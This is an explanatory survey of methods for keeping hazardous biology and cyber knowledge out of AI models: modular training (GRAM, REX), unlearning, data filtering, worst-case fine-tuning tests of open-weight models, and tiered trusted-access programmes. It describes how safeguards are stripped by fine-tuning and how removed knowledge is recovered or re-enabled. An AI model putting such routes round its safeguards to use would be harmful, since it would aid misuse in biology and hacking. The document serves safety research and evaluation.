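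Their test on virology was less convincing. They used a model with 0.7 billion weights and directed 20 common words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small region. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers from the WMDP collection and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. After they repaired the model with general text and retrained it on two of the biology papers, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on biology and 0.03 above it on web pages. The region had evidently held some virology, but retraining on two papers is a very weak attack.

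Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage with a variant called selective gradient masking. When the model trains on text labelled as restricted, only a reserved set of weights changes. The reserved weights are switched off for some of the text labelled as harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network normally. The method is meant for imperfect labels, which are hard to avoid at this scale. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to find, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were flagged correctly.

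The researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject, to measure how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into weights that are not removed. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights meant to hold Spanish, the model was about as capable in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

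They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| How the model lost biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
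| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Gradient masking matched the stricter filter while keeping more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general performance. Part of its apparent resistance came from the masked model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared that model with filtered models whose training was stopped early to match its general performance, the later part of its recovery looked much like that of the model trained with the weaker filter.

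### How GRAM works

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends this approach to several restricted fields at once. Roland and colleagues developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

Every layer of a standard language model includes a block of neurons that seems to hold much of what the model knows. GRAM keeps this block as a core and puts a small module beside it for each restricted field. The layer's output is:

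h_out = Σ m_i · E_i(h_in), for i = 1 to N

Here h_in is the activity that enters the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m_i is a switch, set to 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is always 1. Training and use then go as follows:

1. The developer labels the training text as general or as belonging to one of the restricted fields.
2. When the model reads general text, the core runs and learns. Some of the time a randomly chosen module runs and learns with it.
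3. When the model reads virology, the core and the virology module both run, so the module can build on general knowledge. The module always learns from the text, the core learns from it only part of the time, and the other modules take no part.
4. Before serving a user, the developer deletes or switches off the modules that the user isn't approved for.

With four restricted fields, N is 5, and each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently. One training run therefore produces 2^(N−1) profiles, or 16 in this case.

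The random modules in step 2 keep general performance steady across profiles. In a test on children's stories, a version without them did well on general text with every module off but noticeably worse with one on, because the modules had never been active alongside the core on such text.

Step 3 involves a harder compromise between removing knowledge cleanly and keeping the model capable. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns virology. In the main experiment, they were frozen for only about half of the restricted text and learned from the rest, including virology papers. In tests on the children's stories, letting the general weights learn from all the restricted text improved performance on the topics the model was supposed to keep, but it also left far more of the removed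 topics in those weights. Freezing them completely removed the topics most cleanly but produced the weakest model.

### Comparison with filtering, adapters and unlearning

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with two cheaper methods.

The first uses LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a finished model's weights W alone and adds a correction made from two much smaller sets of numbers, A and B:

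W′ = W + BA

The developer trains a base model on general text only, then trains one such adapter on top of it for each restricted field. The laboratory gets the base model with the virology adapter, and the anonymous user gets the base model alone. Because the base model was never trained on the restricted text, this amounts to filtering the training data while keeping the removed knowledge available in adapters.

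The second, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method. It starts with a model trained on all the data and trains it further to spread probability as evenly as possible over all next words whenever the text is restricted.

The first comparison used about two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. The scores are compute ratios, so a score of 1 means that a model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model trained on all of it.

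| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering in every column. MaxEnt was only slightly worse at first, but fine-tuning brought back nearly all the removed knowledge. LoRA removed the most but was clearly worse at general stories. The scores for removed topics are high even for filtering, because a model that has never read about aliens can still predict most of the words in a story about them. One story began with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring noise. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

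The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted text was 160 million tokens, divided equally between virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary software. Roland and colleagues prepared the general papers in the same way as the restricted ones, so that a model couldn't score well on virology just by knowing what a scientific paper looks like.

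GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering on general text, on the fields they kept and on those they removed, with a fifth of the computing power. With its virology module on, GRAM predicted virology text about as well as the ordinary model (a ratio of 0.98, against 0.95 for LoRA). Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from every removed field. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA all resisted the fine-tuning well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. This agrees with the earlier evidence on unlearning and suggests that isolating knowledge in a module works about as well as leaving it out of training.

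The experiment gives less reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA, which is simpler and whose base model never sees restricted text. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their setting favoured LoRA, since each adapter had little to learn. They found that GRAM did better when a user needed several fields at once. With all four modules on, GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone. LoRA's scores fell in every field when all four adapters were active, presumably because each adapter had been trained without the others. The published results compare one field with all four, so applying them to the profiles with two or three fields is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one.

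The number of modules may matter more. In the tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues raised the number from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text fixed. General performance hardly changed, but removal became somewhat less complete. A developer with dozens of sensitive fields might therefore have to accept more leakage or find more text for each field.

### Half of the labels missing

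All of these results are for training text in which every document has the right label. Roland and colleagues also hid the labels of half the training text in a test on models with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled half as general text. For GRAM, they ran the core and every module on that half and trained them all on it.

With all the restricted fields removed, GRAM averaged 0.60 on them, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA (lower is better). The filtering and LoRA models had trained on half of the virology papers as ordinary text. GRAM had trained on the same papers, but most of what it learned from them seems to have gone into the modules, as absorption would predict. GRAM's general score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

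This is the best argument for GRAM, because real labels are never complete, but it is less decisive than the gap suggests. Roland and colleagues had to change the design to get good results here, mainly by making the modules much smaller. They also hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as a virology discussion in a long forum thread. If it misses every document of one kind, a module may have no similar labelled documents to build on. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. Shilov and colleagues did use labels from a real classifier in their Wikipedia experiment, and gradient masking still did well, but they tested only one broad subject and a small model.

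### Results from 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training text in proportion. At every size, they kept virology and removed the other three fields. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at all seven sizes. With all three methods, performance on the removed fields fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased.

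They suspect this is because small models gain mostly from general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models gain more from a field's specialised content, which a model without the field misses. The trend is encouraging, but it is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, which are what matter for misuse, the larger models were still better at the removed fields than the smaller ones.

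Larger models also appeared to resist fine-tuning better, but the attack used half a million tokens regardless of model size. That was about a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest model and about 0.2 per cent of that used to train the largest. Roland and colleagues recognise that some of the improvement therefore comes from a relatively weaker attack. Someone with a small, fixed collection of good papers would still find it harder to restore the larger model's virology knowledge, but someone who can collect text freely would not face this limit.

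The results for the two largest sizes also come from a single training run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the virology it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined training batches at that size, and don't count it as a real gain.

### What the recovery tests leave out

Even for the 800-million-weight model, the fine-tuning budget was only 1.3 per cent of the restricted text in each field. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens, roughly 600 times that budget, and the models' scores rose. GRAM imitates filtering, so its scores should rise at least as much under the same fine-tuning. They could rise faster, because GRAM's core was trained on some of the restricted papers and a filtered model was not, but nobody has published a test of this.

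All of GRAM's scores also come from predicting text, so they don't show whether a model with its virology module deleted would fail the WMDP questions, or fail to help someone plan an experiment. Prediction scores can overstate how much removed knowledge a model recovers, as they may have done in the medical filtering studies. They can also understate it, because a model might predict virology papers poorly on average and still produce the few facts an attacker wants.

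None of the GRAM models went through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Roland and colleagues say that such training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Conversations used to train an assistant may include unlabeled discussion of virology, which the core could learn from.

### Removable experts in finished models

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, addresses two of these gaps. Its method, REX, adds removable parts to models that are already trained. The researchers scored the modified models on WMDP and then gave them ordinary assistant training.

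It relies on a common design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, the open-weight model in Jin and colleagues' main example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. The researchers copied the experts used most heavily for hazardous text relative to general text. They then trained the router to send hazardous text to the copies, and let only the copies learn from it. The original experts kept learning from general text without the copies, which was meant to make the originals' hazardous knowledge fade. Finally, the researchers deleted the copies and applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

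The table shows Qwen3.5's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. Jin and colleagues had removed life sciences content from those instructions.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, experts attached during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |
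| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the third row and describe REX as the only method they tested that preserves removal under later fine-tuning. That row represents a company that trains its assistant with the experts in place and removes them just before release. A customer who downloads the released model can't fine-tune it with the experts in place, because they are already gone. The fourth row is closer to the customer's situation, and there the score almost doubled after fine-tuning on text with no life science in it.

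Another of their measurements suggests why. Deleting the experts without the round of RMU lowered the score only to 62.9 per cent, so about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing was still in the original weights, and RMU had only suppressed it. Fine-tuning then brought the score back to 63.0 per cent, almost exactly its level before RMU. The same happened with Intern-S2, the second of their three models, which scored 64.3 per cent before RMU and 64.6 per cent after fine-tuning. Deleting the experts does seem to have permanently removed some of the knowledge, though not most of it.

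REX did better on cybersecurity. Qwen3.5's score on those questions fell from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent and recovered to only 35.9 per cent when the model was fine-tuned after the deletion. Still, the biology result supports Roland and colleagues' argument that knowledge should be separated from the start of training because a capability is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. The disadvantage is that a developer can't apply GRAM to a model it already has.

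### Knowledge that doesn't separate

Even a good method can only remove knowledge that is separable from the rest of what a model knows. Cloud and colleagues give biology as an example of entangled capabilities, since general biology includes much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. They write that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could ease this tradeoff.

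In Jin and colleagues' tests, removing hazardous biology knowledge lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Across their three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the loss. On those subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 per cent after REX and 85.8 per cent after RMU alone, while its scores on the other subjects differed by no more than a point. The vaccine laboratory could use the full model, but a medical student using the public one would notice its lower accuracy in biology and health.

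*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) shows the opposite problem, in which knowledge survives because other texts support it. The researchers wanted to be able to remove single sources, for example after a copyright claim. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of removable neurons alongside a shared set. When they switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most facts that appeared only in that article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood a relearning attack that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

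Some facts that appeared in only one article also survived. Ghosal and colleagues retrained the model without the article and found that it could still predict those facts, apparently by inferring them from related text. This is the right outcome for copyright, because the knowledge no longer comes from the disputed source, but it is a problem for hazardous knowledge. If a model can infer a fact about a virus from permitted biology, neither deleting the virology module nor perfectly filtering the training data will keep that fact out of the model.

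Knowledge of Lisp and nuclear physics may be easier to separate from a model's other knowledge than knowledge of virology is, and GRAM's averages over four fields would not show such differences. Anthropic calls entanglement a "deeper open problem" for both filtering and modules.

### Where the deleted module goes

Removing a module protects a published model only if the module is missing from the released files. If a developer published the weights with the restricted modules merely switched off, anyone who downloaded them could switch the modules back on. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a module up from 0 to 1, the model's performance in the module's field rose smoothly to about the ordinary level without retraining, and its general performance stayed the same. A company that keeps control of the setting could therefore offer partial access.

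When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can prevent users from turning on the virology module, so a jailbreak would elicit as little virology as it would from a separately filtered model. But the module is still stored on those servers for the laboratory, and an intruder who could change an account's settings could turn it on without copying the weights.

Anthropic has shown interest in both uses. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, it mentioned modular training among methods that may be promising for making them safer. But the company has not applied GRAM to any production Claude model and says it isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has reported using GRAM at the scale of a leading model. Roland and colleagues expect that building the method into a company's training system would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

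Like filtering, modules are also vulnerable to knowledge that a user pastes into the prompt. When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether removal would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge or keep learning after release. The reply was that it would, because an attacker would first have to supply a great deal of virology, which a company could spot in the prompt and then intervene. A company can do this only with models it runs itself.

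## Developers' tests before publishing a model's weights

A developer can't recall published weights, so its last chance to find out how people could misuse a model is before release. Developers have often estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how reliably the model refuses unsafe requests. OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that such tests cover only the released version, which an attacker can change.

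The difference can be large. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, a set of questions about creating biological threats that called for long written answers. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After further training it scored higher than human experts, whose mark was about 20 per cent. Part of the rise came from new skill and part from the end of the refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of testing tools from the research group FAR.AI, isolates the effect of removing safeguards:

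safety gap = C(safeguards removed) − C(as released)

C is the model's score on a test of dangerous capability.

Many legitimate users also want open weights so that they can change the model. Amazon's announcement of its open-weight model Ergo mentions customers who want to customise a model with their own data (Amazon, 2026). The software project PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning Meta's Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it in October 2026 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

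### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers tried to build the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b they could, a test they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training system, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept both versions private.

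They wanted to know whether either version would reach the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They mainly compared the versions with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. The table combines results from the study with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

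| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Multiple choice on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two | One point higher |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Lower | Lower |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower | Lower |

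The one-point lead over o3 means little because the study used a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in the model card, which covers the released version, o3 comes first on that test too. The more informative result is that gpt-oss could answer difficult written questions but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, with a browser.

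The cybersecurity training achieved less. On professional-level hacking challenges, the specialised version scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement over ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Without hints, no model completed any of five exercises on simulated networks. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which extra training on hacking did little to improve.

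OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. They write that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

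### What the test can and can't show

The result is probably a high estimate of what most attackers could have done with gpt-oss in 2025. Few of them had training methods as good as OpenAI's, and the researchers note that preparing some of the data took more expertise than a novice has. But most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with far less money could probably have achieved much of it.

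OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as likely lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them. The researchers also note that their training sets were small and that the model could be trained on the text OpenAI had filtered out. They doubt that training on this text would bring quick gains, because the filtering seems to have had little effect. People can also keep applying newer methods to the same weights for years, so the August 2025 results are not an upper limit.

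METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what it published. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask METR whether to release the weights. The review also left out attackers who build on somebody else's work, and METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version.

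According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from METR and two other reviewers, including 9 of the 12 most urgent. For instance, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill. METR remained concerned about how OpenAI decides what counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those thresholds are sensible, although they can see how gpt-oss compares with o3.

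### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's comparison with other open models estimates the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already download. As a rough formula:

marginal risk ≈ C(new model) − C(best existing open model)

The argument for this comparison is that a developer controls only its own releases. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding a new one keeps it from vaccine laboratories but doesn't reduce what an attacker can do. OpenAI's comparison was also strict in one respect. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology but not the three rival models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

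The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores at most 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology. Ten releases could raise the best open score by 30 points without breaking the rule. The OpenAI researchers themselves give a similar warning and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

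The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first the company compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself was no less dangerous. Supporters of the comparison would call this appropriate because an attacker now had other options, while critics would object that other companies' releases had made gpt-oss look safer.

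The comparison also depends on evidence about the older models, and Casper and colleagues found no mention of worst-case tests in the technical reports for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. If each developer justifies its release by comparing it with earlier models, a series of models can be released without anyone having assessed the total risk. A model that scores the same as older ones may still add risk if more people can run it. gpt-oss-120b, for example, runs on a single high-end chip.

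OpenAI says it gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public. That seems at least as good a reason to set an absolute limit, since nobody can reverse a mistake. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI supports such a limit, arguing that the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities at all. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, emphasises the benefits to defenders. His company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help protect itself during a security breach. Papadatos thinks this benefit is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

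The objection is weaker for gpt-oss, because OpenAI also judged the model against an absolute standard. A developer that only compared its model with earlier open models could justify publishing almost any model, provided the previous one was nearly as dangerous.

### What other developers report

Worst-case tests remain rare. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language model families released between January and October 2025.

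| What the documentation reports | Model families |
|---|---|
| Worst-case fine-tuning tests and safety-related data curation | gpt-oss |
| Safety-related data curation only | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4 |
| Neither | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 |

None of the ten developers reported training its model to resist tampering. The middle row is less reassuring than it looks because the documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 has at most three sentences on the subject, and some of the other descriptions concern data for later training, not the removal of hazardous text before pre-training. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have taken a measure without reporting it.

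The evidence on 2026 releases is less complete. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. For a model like GLM-5.2, an ordinary test already measures most of what the model could do for an attacker who removed its refusals, but not what extra training in biology might add.

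Developers have little incentive to run worst-case tests, which take skilled staff and computing power. A bad result would also be a reason to withhold a model the company wants to publish. Published results may therefore over-represent models that passed. If regulators or customers look only at the released version, a developer can satisfy them just by adding refusals.

Government pressure on developers is uneven. The European Union's AI Act has an exemption for open-source models, but it does not cover the most advanced ones, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones. The US government considered banning open weights in 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source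 AI* (2026).

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are now roughly three to seven months behind the best public closed models, depending on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first matched the scores of leading open models on a broad index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, a closed model had reached the level of the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier. The gap for Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days.

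Other estimates are similar. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months on an index by the research group Epoch AI, and calculates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry estimates a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Casper and colleagues earlier cited estimates of 6 to 12 months for general ability, so the gap may have narrowed, although the methods differ.

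An average can hide large differences between subjects. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on a coding test, while Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model on Raschka's index, scored 75.2. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Kimi scored 35.7 and Fable scored 70.2. There is less evidence on hazardous biology. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SaferAI's own biology and hacking tasks. These figures exclude any stronger models that companies have not released.

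Even so, open models have probably passed the level at which OpenAI became concerned about biology. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High in July 2025, nearly a year and a half before Raschka's comparison. The gpt-oss study predicted that even small open models might eventually reach High, and said that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. Repeating the study's test on one of the best open models of December 2026 could easily give a different answer.

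## Access tiers in commercial service

A company that keeps a model's weights private can decide who can use the model's full abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI do this in cybersecurity, and OpenAI also does it in biology. They set up most of these programmes in 2026 and have rewritten the rules several times since.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely, and wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers got similar models. In June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. NATO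 and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, is open to far more people. It used to have one tier, which covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all including Mythos, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program*.

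| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

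Individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence that they do this kind of work, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report from an earlier job. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

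Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in all three tiers. The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a company with Specialized Access faces the same blocks on biology questions as any other customer.

Anthropic retains data from the programme to look for misuse, and by default people can review what its automated systems flag. However, organisations already exempt from data retention for certain Claude models can use the programme internally without data retention.

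### OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes

OpenAI announced a pilot of its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By April it planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. The programme is now part of a product suite called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work, but Daybreak Red, which is for more advanced security testing, is open only to organisations.

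Applicants describe their security work and give OpenAI information to verify their identity. Individuals must be at least 18 and, since September, must protect their accounts with hardware security keys, small devices that resist phishing and remote copying. Approved users must then turn on the looser safeguards, which are off by default. They may not offer this access to their own customers.

What each tier unlocks depends on the model. The table shows the position OpenAI described at the end of November 2026.

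| Model | Everyone else | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
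| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The rules for Astra are stricter because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, the public could use it for tasks such as secure code review but not for writing exploits. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities and said Blue users would get it later. Nearly three months after the release, Blue access alone still did not loosen Astra's safeguards.

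Astra also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from members of the public whose accounts OpenAI judges to be higher risk. In effect, these accounts form a tier below the ordinary one, and users don't apply for it.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, is also rated Critical, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Customers can use it only from network addresses on an approved list. Approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt a customer from data retention, which OpenAI handles separately.

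### OpenAI's programmes for biology

The vaccine laboratory would probably apply for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*). An organisation must show that its research has a clear public benefit, that it has controls against misuse by its own staff, and that a named person is responsible for safety (OpenAI, *Request access*). The person who submits the application also goes through a government ID check.

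GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers more advanced biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* mentions stricter monitoring for Discovery users, presumably because their review is less demanding. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate plan.

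The looser safeguards make safety depend heavily on the approval process. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". OpenAI trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. The company monitors use but does not run automated systems that block unsafe answers as the model writes them. If a malicious user gained access to the laboratory's account, OpenAI might discover the misuse only after the model had answered.

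Organisations that don't need a specialised model can apply for a separate tier covering OpenAI's general models. The contract for this tier, which accompanies OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. OpenAI has also given GPT-Rosalind to selected public health and biodefence bodies, including the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines.

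### What the public models already know

| Programme | Model for approved users | Difference from the public service |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Looser safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Looser safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, as well as general models | Extra training for the Cyber models, looser safeguards for the others |
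| Trusted Access for Biology Research | General OpenAI models | Access for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind | GPT-Rosalind models | Extra biology training and fewer refusals |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the widely available Claude Fable 5 as the same model as Mythos 5, with dual-use cyber work blocked. OpenAI does serve different weights to some approved users, but it made those models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by further training general models that the public can use. Neither company claims that its public model lacks the restricted knowledge.

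OpenAI's tests suggest that its specialised cyber models differ from its general ones more in which requests they refuse than in capability. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them under standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, which removes the surrounding classifiers. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Since removing the classifiers made little difference, the main barrier to these requests must have been Sol's trained refusals.

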